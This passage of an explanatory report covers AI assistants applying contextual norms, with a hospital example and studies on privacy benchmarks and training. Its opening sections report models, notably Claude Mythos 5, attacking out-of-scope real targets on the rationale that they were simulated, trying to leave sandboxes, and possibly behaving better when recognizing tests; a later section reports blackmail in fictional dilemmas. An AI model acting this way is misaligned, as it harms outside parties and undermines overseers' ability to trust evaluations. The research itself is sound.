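In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, one unambiguous line was always enough to make the model drop its original plan. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while the institute put its prohibition in a long summary. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that instructions about scope would usually come from the user or the system's operator, not from a summary.

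The researchers argue that Mythos 5's reasoning was motivated by the task, because its errors always favored continuing. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

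The problem extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models, all versions of Claude.

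A model may not consider the harm unless someone asks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. As with Opus 4.7 and permission, a model's correct answer when asked was weak evidence that it would raise the question itself.

Another of the institute's reports, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It also sometimes attacked targets that it had described earlier in the run as likely to be real. These results are harder to interpret because the tests were simulated and the model said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

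### Newer models and training to stop

Later Claude models do better in tests based on these incidents, but how much better depends on the test. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution was out of scope, and coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises with a clearly stated scope and measured how often a model tried to attack an outsider.

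| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercises | Attempt to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's coding tasks | Attempted attack in the institute's exercises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate in every column. The rates for the two newest models are around 30% in one set of exercises and no more than 1% in the other. Different definitions partly explain the gap, since Anthropic counted several kinds of severe action, such as faking an identity, while the institute's column covers only the final stage of an attack. Anthropic's exercises also used an AI system that tried to provoke bad behavior. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of how often the models would cause harm in real use.

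In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they said that the environment was simulated, and they were right. The same reasoning was a serious error on the real internet. Even when a model correctly believes it is in a simulation, it is still concerning if it treats that belief as permission to cause harm, because it may be wrong the next time.

Evaluation awareness could also make the newer models look better aligned than they are. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that the institute's exercises were testing its alignment, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

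Anthropic has some more direct evidence that training can help. The company makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. As with a novelty task, the builder knows the right response in advance, but here the reward depends on what the model does, not on how it describes its situation.

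Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model's training. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the model trained without them much more usable, though it also had other changes. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and doubts that the tasks were a major cause of the laziness.

To measure the effect of such tasks, Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of them. It then used 12 simulated scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, which another AI model rated from 1 (best) to 10. The average rating was about 5.2 for the partly trained version, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the additional tasks. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause for the biased reasoning or explained why it was so severe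 in Mythos 5.

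## What does a novelty label leave out about which norms apply?

A novelty label records where a request came from but not who is allowed to do what, so it doesn't determine whether the assistant should grant the request. The table shows four requests the assistant might receive at the hospital, sorted by how familiar they look to a model trained in the office and by whether the office's norms still give the right response.

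| | Office norms still work | Norms have changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | A manager asks which meeting room is free at three. | Hale's employer asks, "Where is Hale at three?" |
| **Looks unfamiliar** | A clerk asks in Swahili which meeting room is free at three. | A theatre nurse asks for tomorrow's operating list. |

A good detector can separate the familiar requests in this table from the unfamiliar ones, but the assistant needs to know which requests it may answer. The employer's question has the same wording as hundreds of harmless office requests, but the employer isn't entitled to know about an oncology appointment. A detector may rate the clerk's question as very unusual, as Feng and colleagues' misconduct monitor did with safe Swahili conversations, but the clerk is allowed to have the answer whatever language the question is in.

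Labeling by source is even less informative here. All four requests come from the hospital, so the answer key marks all four as foreign.

### Same inputs, same labels, different right acts

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, install the same assistant and send it the same mix of requests. North lets nurses see the appointments of every patient on their ward, while South lets them see only those of patients in their own care. A nurse asks where a patient named Hale will be at three o'clock. Hale is on the nurse's ward but not in the nurse's care. The assistant should answer at North and refuse at South.

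Let z be the novelty label and g any rule that chooses an act from that label. The argument has four steps:

1. Both hospitals are foreign to the office, so z = 1 for the nurse's request in both.
2. The rule therefore chooses the same act, g(1), in both.
3. The right acts differ.
4. The rule is therefore wrong in at least one hospital.

The novelty label therefore doesn't determine the right act. Adding the request x to the rule's inputs doesn't help, because x is also the same at both hospitals. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a rule that answers with probability d is wrong with probability 1 − d at North and d at South. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time at one of the hospitals.

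A more accurate detector wouldn't help, since the labels in this example are already correct. But this argument only holds if the assistant can't tell which hospital it is in or look up the local policy.

The label is also too coarse within a single hospital. Hale's nurse and Hale's employer both get z = 1, so a rule that uses only the label must treat them alike. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about appointments are entitled to an answer. Answering everyone leads to a wrongful disclosure 30% of the time, while refusing everyone leads to a wrongful refusal 70% of the time. Refusing everyone is better if a wrongful disclosure does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

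The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme version of the same problem, in which the pictures stay the same but everything we used to call a cat is now a dog, and the reverse. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new data relate.

### When only the right answer changes

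Concept shift is a change in the right answer for the same input. In its pure form, the inputs keep their distribution while the relationship between inputs and answers changes:

P_old(X) = P_new(X), but P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X)

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a medical example. A model predicts remission or complications from facts such as a patient's age and the severity of their flu. Later, doctors start to count other outcomes as complications. The patients may be just like those in the training data, but the right prediction for some of them has changed.

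*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls a pure concept shift "unidentifiable" when a detector has only the inputs, because the distribution of the detector's scores stays the same.

Monitoring how the model uses its inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) studies monitors that track how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. If the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, the distribution of those contributions also stays the same, even when the predictions have become wrong.

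Many real changes combine a concept shift with a change in the inputs, which a detector could pick up. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the two can occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a robot that switches from working with medical staff to working with patients in the same hospital. A detector might respond to the patients' gowns or movements, but that response would not show what the robot may tell a patient.

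Detecting a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged requires correct answers from the new setting. A few may be enough. If the office rule is wrong for 30% of hospital requests, the chance that it gives the correct answer for all of ten randomly chosen requests is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). Learning the new rule usually takes more examples, because a single disagreement shows that the old rule failed but not what replaced it.

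### Changing one part of the situation at a time

Contextual integrity can describe what the label omits. It is the theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the theory, tied privacy to the norms of particular contexts in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. When Hale's nurse learns about an appointment in order to prepare the treatment, Hale loses no privacy, because the information has gone where it should.

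The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters. Suppose the assistant tells Hale's nurse when Hale's oncology appointment is so the nurse can prepare the treatment, and the hospital's norms allow this. The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter | Appropriate flow | Change that could make it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: whom the information is about | Hale, who is in the nurse's care | A patient on another ward |
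| Sender: who passes it on | The hospital's assistant | A visitor who glimpsed the appointment list |
| Recipient: who receives it | Hale's nurse | Hale's employer |
| Information type: what it concerns | The time of an appointment | Notes from Hale's psychotherapy |
| Transmission principle: the condition for sharing it | The nurse needs it for treatment | The nurse is curious |

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) explains that changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which could breach a norm. Whether it does depends on all the parameters together. Telling Hale's employer about the appointment is normally wrong, but it may be fine if Hale has agreed to it, because the change in transmission principle then makes up for the change in recipient.

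The size of a change in the text is a poor guide to its importance. An unfamiliar drug name could raise a request's perplexity considerably without affecting who may read the request. Replacing "nurse" with "employer" changes one common word but reverses the right response.

Some of the parameters may also be missing from the input. "Where is Hale at three?" identifies a subject and a type of information, but not the recipient or the reason for asking. Nissenbaum cites surveys showing that people interpret such incomplete descriptions differently. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, finds that some studies use only a subset of the parameters and at least one mentions none of them.

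Nissenbaum also warns against treating contexts as places. Suppose Hale is both a nurse and a patient at a hospital, and might have a shift or an appointment there at three o'clock. A colleague arranging cover may ask about the shift, as an office colleague might, but has no claim to know about the appointment. The label "hospital" fits both cases, so it doesn't show whether workplace or healthcare norms apply.

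A new practice may have no close precedent to guide the decision, or it may conflict with an established norm. When there is a conflict, Nissenbaum presumes the norm should stand, then compares it with the new practice in terms of the interests of the people affected, broader ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. For example, patients who expect their employers to see their records may lie to doctors or avoid seeing them, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. But the same purpose can justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes. A detector might score both disclosures as equally novel.

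This comparison doesn't always produce an agreed answer. People disagree about what healthcare is for, including whether preventing disease matters more than curing it. Nissenbaum also concedes that an established norm may have survived because it suits the powerful. Knowing all five parameters clarifies the hospital's decision but may not settle it.

### Can the same fact count on both sides?

Even a complete list of relevant facts might not show how each one matters. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and against it in another. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about beliefs. If something looks red, you normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if you think a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason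 to believe it is blue.

An answer would help the caller find Hale. That is a reason to answer a colleague who has a question about the budget, but a reason to refuse an estranged relative who has threatened Hale. On Dancy's view, the relative's case need not involve a good reason to answer that is outweighed by the danger, because the same fact can count against answering.

Dancy uses holism to support moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on having a suitable set of principles. Earlier cases can still help by showing how a feature might matter, but they can't establish that it must matter the same way next time.

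Philosophers who defend general principles have several replies. One, from Hooker's (1999) paper, also called *Moral Particularism*, is to put the missing context into the principle. Giving someone pleasure doesn't always count in favor of an act, since the pleasure may be sadistic, but giving someone non-sadistic pleasure always does. Keeping a promise always counts in favor if the promise was morally permissible and wasn't obtained by coercion or deception. The assistant's principle could be that helping someone find Hale counts in favor of answering when that person is entitled to know.

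Dancy answers that this confuses two roles. The caller's need to find Hale is the reason to answer. The caller's entitlement is an enabling condition, which allows the need to count as a reason but is not itself a reason. Adding enough such conditions to a principle may guarantee that it contains a reason, but Dancy sees no argument that every reason requires such a guarantee.

Another reply is that there can be moral principles even though a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another. The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that these changes could follow a pattern that a limited set of principles describes. Some philosophers also defend principles that hold only under normal conditions. "Lying is wrong" might be true in this sense even though it doesn't apply to a game in which bluffing is part of the fun.

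Novelty detection could help in applying this last kind of principle, since an unfamiliar input may be a sign that conditions aren't normal. But that sign is unreliable, because conditions can change while the words stay familiar, as in the employer's question.

On either view, the assistant needs to know whether the caller is entitled to find Hale, and a novelty label doesn't include that. The two sides differ more over what the hospital could write down. If reasons follow a manageable pattern, a list of rules could in principle cover new requests. Otherwise, past rulings can guide the assistant but don't settle the next case. Hooker adds that people find it hard to form stable expectations when moral requirements aren't tied to concrete terms. Patients need to know who will see their records, so the hospital has a reason to publish clear rules even if they are sometimes imperfect.

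### When the wording of a rule runs out

Written rules leave some cases open. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture".

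Hart argues that better drafting can't remove it, because the people who write a rule can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned cars chose peace and quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they may never have considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could play. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make that choice, which makes the aim of the rule more definite.

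Suppose the hospital's rule is that staff may see the appointments of patients in their care. Hale's nurse clearly qualifies, but a pharmacist who prepares Hale's drugs without ever meeting Hale may or may not qualify. Until the hospital decides, someone building a test may have no settled answer to record about the pharmacist.

Hart's account gives some support to using novelty as a warning. Hart describes the plain cases of a rule as "the familiar ones", which recur in similar contexts and on which people generally agree. The rule's wording is therefore less likely to settle an unfamiliar case.

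Novelty is only loosely connected, however, to uncertainty about whether a rule applies. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts a counterexample from Hart's critic Lon Fuller, in which patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a familiar object and plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that we can't know whether the park's ban on vehicles applies without considering its purpose. Conversely, a car with an unusual body might look nothing like the cars in a model's training data, but the ban would clearly cover it.

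### Asking when something looks new

The hospital could address these gaps by treating novelty as a reason to investigate rather than a guide to what to do. If the assistant asks the records officer about the operating list, it can learn the new norm before it does any harm.

How much this recovers depends on how often unfamiliar requests and changed norms coincide. Suppose 1,000 hospital requests fall into the four groups as follows:

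| | Office norms still work | Norms have changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Looks familiar** | 600 | 50 |
| **Looks unfamiliar** | 150 | 200 |

If the assistant asks about every request that looks unfamiliar, it asks 350 questions. Of these, 200 concern requests for which the office's norms no longer work, which is 80% of all such requests. The assistant doesn't ask about the other 50, including the one from Hale's employer. These figures assume a detector that sorts the rows perfectly, so better novelty detection can't improve them.

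The assistant also has to ask what it is permitted to do. In Anthropic's replays of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company but almost never asked on its own whether it had permission to enter the company's system.

Whom the assistant asks matters too. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another tried to obtain it. The simulations varied whether the activity required the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. For example, after someone buys a laptop online, the delivery team needs the buyer's home address, but the shop's marketing team does not.

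With the standard setup, the model holding the information always withheld it when the activity didn't require it and the person asking had no relevant role. It always shared the information when the activity required it and the person was entitled to it. But when a genuine process required the information, which made the request look ordinary, all four models tested sometimes gave it to the wrong person.

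In one conversation, a man posing as an immigration officer asks a woman for her Social Security number. She asks for an official way to verify his identity. He replies that public channels can't verify the review and that the secure portal requires her number. After he warns that a delay could threaten her immigration status, she gives it to him. Her questions were sensible, but the answers came from the person she needed to verify. The hospital assistant would also have to confirm a caller's role with the records officer or a staff directory, not with the caller.

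Ebead and colleagues made the holder more suspicious in general by giving it memories of being skeptical. It became more reluctant to share information, but it sometimes kept refusing people who were entitled to it. These results come from a limited set of models and scenarios. Because the scenarios differed in more than need and entitlement, the results don't isolate the cause of each failure.

### Adding roles and permissions to the input

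The argument about North and South depends on the two hospitals sending identical inputs. The inputs differ if each request includes the caller's verified role, a list of the staff who care for Hale and the hospital's policy. A single rule that depends on the policy can then permit an answer to the nurse at North but not at South. The underdetermination came from missing information, which a developer can sometimes supply.

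A setting with 5 kinds of sender, 20 kinds of recipient, 3 kinds of subject, 10 types of information and 6 transmission principles has 18,000 possible flows. Nissenbaum allows for simplifications in carefully defined settings and gives hospital access control as an example. If the assistant is always the sender and the hospital groups information into two levels of sensitivity, 720 flows remain. Many of these would never occur, and one rule could cover many others.

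Such simplifications rely on assumptions about the setting. An office assistant could reasonably treat everyone in the calendar as an employee and leave the subject out of consideration. In the hospital, that shortcut would hide the difference between Hale's shift and Hale's appointment.

Five parameters may also be too few. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has proposed a sixth, how the recipient will use the information, and is increasingly persuaded by the idea. For example, a manager who properly receives Hale's sick note to arrange cover might then improperly use it to decide on a promotion.

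Richer inputs don't automatically make a novelty detector more useful. A new staff number is as new as a new role, but only the role affects what the caller may see. Once the assistant can verify the role and read the relevant permission, it can decide the request without a novelty score. The score is more useful when the policy doesn't cover the request, as with the pharmacist.

### Labeling the norms themselves

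A builder can also record the right response instead of the source. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) does this for privacy by taking cases from legal documents and court decisions and breaking them into the five parameters. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,348 of its cases, each marked as permitted, prohibited or outside the scope of a particular law.

Labels of this kind separate the columns of the original table. Hale's employer and Hale's nurse can get different labels even if they use the same words, and the clerk's Swahili request can get the same label as its English equivalent. These labels can also reveal a concept shift, because they supply the right answers, which a detector lacks.

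They are more expensive than novelty labels, since someone with the authority to decide has to do so first.

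## Can judgments about which norms apply be checked?

A program can check a judgment about norms once someone has recorded the right answer. Researchers have taken such answers from specially written cases, laws and people's ratings. They have also tested whether a model's judgments stay the same when nothing relevant changes, which requires no recorded answer.

### Rewards from constructed cases

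Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to decide what to disclose while carrying out a task. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes how they built the training data:

1. They combined a type of task (such as writing an email), a domain (such as healthcare) and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
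2. GPT-4 turned each combination into a short scenario and listed the kinds of information that the task required and the kinds that the assistant should withhold.
3. GPT-4 filled in names and details, then picked out keywords for the required and restricted information.

This produced 729 examples, of which 590 were for training. The model reasons about what is appropriate and then writes its message, and a program searches the message for the keywords. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, the reward is:

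R = |A_present|/|A| − |D_present|/|D|

A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

Suppose the office assistant, now in the hospital, writes to Hale's nurse about a treatment. The nurse needs four details, and two others, such as Hale's salary, are restricted. A message with three of the required details and one restricted detail scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. A message that discloses everything or nothing scores 0. Unlike a reward for secrecy alone, this score rewards only distinguishing required details from restricted ones.

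The table shows the share of test examples in which each model succeeded, before and after training.

| Model | Included everything required | Withheld everything restricted | Did both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
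| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations, longer inputs and detailed use of software tools. Among the smaller Qwen model's helpful responses, 52.4% originally leaked sensitive information. Prompting the model to reason about contextual integrity reduced that share to 45.7%, and training reduced it to 33.9% without making the model less helpful on average.

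Keywords are a crude way to recognize a disclosure. If "oncology" is restricted, a model can reveal the secret by writing "Hale is having chemotherapy" without a penalty, but it is penalized for writing "I can't discuss oncology appointments" even if Hale has none. Lan calls the reward simple and auditable but coarse. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, also object that a language model wrote the keyword lists, so the training uses no human judgments about what is appropriate. The result on PrivacyLens partly addresses this objection, because people annotated that benchmark.

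### Rewards from legal verdicts

Laws provide answers that don't depend on a language model's opinion. Hu and colleagues used their legal cases to train a model on the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and AI Act, and on HIPAA, the US medical records law. They first trained it on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and checked by a program against the recorded verdicts. They then trained it on the same cases with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

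They also tested whether the models could identify the parts of each case, for instance by asking who sent the information.

| Model, each built on the one above | Correct verdicts | Parts of the case identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| OpenThinker-7B, trained on science and mathematics | 79.7% | 60.7% |
| After learning from written legal reasoning | 87.4% | 71.8% |
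| After reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 75.3% |

Most of the gain in verdict accuracy came before reinforcement learning. The published accuracies imply that reinforcement learning added a net four correct verdicts in about 1,270 test cases, three under GDPR and one under HIPAA. It improved the identification of parts more, by 3.6 percentage points, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

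OpenThinker reached more correct verdicts than the original Qwen model but was much worse at identifying who was sending what to whom. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the situation. Also, about 78% of the GDPR cases are violations, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would get most of them right.

Legal verdicts also cover only some of the norms the assistant needs to apply. The law might let any nurse on a ward see Hale's appointments, while hospital policy lets only the nurses treating Hale see them. A model trained only on the law would then answer some requests that it should refuse.

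### Asking people

Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is, because privacy depends on social expectations. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents. The annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better response and explained their choice.

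Two annotators agreed on whether a response leaked information 78.4% of the time, and on whether it left something out 75.8% of the time. These figures look similar, but some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Annotators marked 16.5% of responses as leaving something out. Two people marking omissions at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²), so kappa for omissions is only about 0.12, compared with 0.56 for leaks and 0.61 for the choice of the better response. Annotators also had less information for judging omissions, because they saw the two responses but not the agent's full record of what it had read.

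Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if three language models all found a leak in at least one response and most of the models' comparisons favored the same response. This probably removed many of the cases people would find hardest, so people might agree less on ordinary cases.

Disagreement among raters limits how often any model can match an individual rater. If raters split in the same proportion on every response, 78.4% agreement between pairs of raters implies a split of about 88 to 12. A model that always gave the majority answer would then match a randomly chosen rater 88% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some responses and evenly divided on the rest, the limit would be 78%.

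Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model's privacy ratings had an agreement score of 0.74 with the average human rating but only 0.51 with individuals' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individuals agreed with one another about as weakly, at 0.54. The model had learned a general view of privacy that many raters didn't fully share.

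Despite these limits, human ratings can be used for training. Tamber and colleagues showed a language model what people had said about two earlier responses to a prompt, then had it score new responses to the same prompt. Small models trained with these scores matched human privacy norms better on the new dataset and on existing benchmarks.

### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Privacy ratings usually concern a finished response. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier step, moral sensitivity. They gave scenarios to six language models and to people without training in philosophy, and asked which features mattered morally. Other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them.

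The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Four models identified relevant features significantly better than the human respondents, and none did significantly worse. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories, with less morally loaded language and relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the human respondents, and none did significantly better.

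The researchers estimated each model's performance as a coefficient β, where 1/(1 + e^(−β)) is the estimated chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowers that chance from about 53% to 41%. This reversed the conclusion, but raters still often preferred the model's answer.

The irrelevant details may not be the only cause. The new scenarios also couldn't have appeared in the models' training data, and they contained fewer words such as "steal" that signal a moral issue. The human answers were stronger than typical ones because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

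Members of the public rated professional philosophers no higher than the other human respondents on any of the five skills tested. But these raters might have missed any subtle points the philosophers noticed. A hospital would face the same problem when deciding whether patients, nurses or ethicists should grade its assistant.

In the second experiment, an average of 73% of raters chose the more popular answer in each comparison. That is less agreement than it appears, because if eight or nine people choose at random between two answers, the larger group will contain about 64% of them on average.

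### Testing for consistency

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tried to avoid both human and AI raters. Human ratings are expensive, and people on survey platforms increasingly submit answers written by AI. Using a language model as the rater is circular, because someone would first have to show that the model has moral sensitivity.

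Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, instead tests whether a model names the same relevant features after an irrelevant change. It has 1,000 short scenarios that cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm and loyalty, in four areas of life. The researchers varied each scenario by adding irrelevant details or by putting an unrelated chat or an unrelated emotional or neutral story before it.

To compare a model's lists of features, they used a second model that represents a text as 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, and it is 1 when the directions are the same. For a list F from the original scenario and a list G from the altered one, the score is:

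S(F, G) = (1/|F|) Σ_{f in F} max_{g in G} cos(f, g)

The researchers compared each feature with its closest match in the other list and averaged the results. For example, if the original list contains "Hale's privacy" and "the nurse's need to prepare", and their closest matches in the altered list score 0.9 and 0.7, the overall score is 0.8. The researchers computed the score in both directions.

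As a baseline, 500 pairs of unrelated scenarios had an average score between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. For irrelevant changes, the eight main models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, well above the baseline in every condition. A much smaller model scored close to the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

Kilov and colleagues consider this more encouraging than the results of their 2025 study. But the two results are compatible. The earlier study measured the quality of the answers, while MORPH-1K measures their stability, and a model could give stable answers that all overlook the same important fact.

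An average score can also stay high when a model drops one decisive feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a request, including that the caller isn't entitled to the information. After an irrelevant change, it omits that feature but keeps the other nine. If those nine score 0.9 and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.6, the overall score is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages. The number of features changed significantly in most conditions. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change of format, but acknowledge that their measure might be too coarse to detect a change in moral content.

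The procedure may also make the models look steadier than they are in use, because it combines the features from three responses to each version of a scenario, while a user normally sees only one. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports that GPT-5 disclosed different personal details when given identical prompts. Over 40 tasks, its rate of privacy violations rose from 9.6% to 25.1% when each prompt was run five times.

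### Changing a fact that matters

Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score perfectly on consistency by always giving the same generic answer. Comparison with unrelated scenarios would expose a model that used a single list of features for everything, because it would score 1 on those too. But a model with one list for medical privacy and another for fairness at work would pass, because its answers would differ between unrelated scenarios and stay stable when a scenario was altered. It would also list the same features for Hale's nurse and Hale's employer.

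A better test also changes a relevant fact and requires a different answer. Suppose the hospital lets nurses see the appointments of patients in their care and lets patients give other people access to their own appointments.

| Request for the time of Hale's appointment | Right response |
|---|---|
| Hale's nurse asks. | Answer |
| Hale's nurse asks and mentions the rain. | Answer |
| The same nurse asks after moving to another patient's care. | Refuse |
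| Hale's employer asks, with Hale's recorded permission. | Answer |

An assistant that always answers gets three of the four right. One that answers every nurse and refuses every employer gets only two right, even though it appears more careful. If credit required all four responses to be right, both would fail, and an assistant that guessed at random would pass only one time in 16.

Ebead and colleagues follow a similar principle in their simulated conversations, which vary need and entitlement. Withholding is right in three of their four scenario types, so they report results for each type separately. Otherwise, a model that never shared anything could appear to do well.

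Tests like these still depend on someone's judgment about which facts matter. For MORPH-1K, two experts checked a sample of 30 scenarios and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. Judging that a detail is irrelevant is often easier than deciding the case. The hospital may not have decided whether a pharmacist can see Hale's appointments, but everyone can agree that the weather shouldn't affect the answer. A developer can therefore test for some errors before the hospital settles the norm. But the hospital has to decide before the developer can test whether the assistant responds correctly to a relevant change.

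### Training the choice of strategy first

Johnson and colleagues propose training a model first to recognize which strategy a situation calls for, such as intellectual humility, and then, separately, to carry it out well.

The hospital assistant could first choose whether to answer directly, read the policy or ask the records officer. A program could compare the assistant's choices with an experienced clerk's. In the second step, the developer would reward the assistant for finding the right rule in the policy or asking the officer a useful question. If the assistant made a mistake, the developer could tell whether it had chosen the wrong strategy or carried out the right one badly.

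The second step needs its own reward, because a model can identify the right approach without following it. When Anthropic added signs that a target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility far more often but didn't change its behavior significantly. An assistant rewarded only for saying "I should ask the records officer" might learn to say that and then answer anyway.

Johnson and colleagues also propose training the choice and the output together, with a reward for explaining the choice plausibly. This method has a similar weakness, since a plausible explanation may not describe what determined the choice.

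They doubt that benchmarks can fully measure wisdom. A test case has to contain as much context as a real situation, and the grader has to evaluate the reasoning as well as the result. Many psychology tests are already in models' training data, so researchers would need new cases with the same structure. The difference between Kilov and colleagues' published and new scenarios suggests this concern is justified.

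Johnson and colleagues propose writing detailed new dilemmas and having people score the models' reasoning against criteria set in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their scores agreed with people's. The researchers still see no substitute for real-world experience and recommend introducing such systems slowly. A hospital could start by letting the assistant draft answers that a clerk approves.

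### Does trained judgment carry over?

Training on cases that closely resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behavior elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a strong goal and could achieve it unethically, such as by blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved.

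| Training data | Misbehavior on the dilemmas |
|---|---:|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those explained dilemmas | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 1% or less |

The advice data had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the larger set of explained dilemmas. It also resembled the test much less, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet the model trained on the advice data had the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on close copies of the test had not reduced misbehavior in such assessments.

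The quality of the written advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

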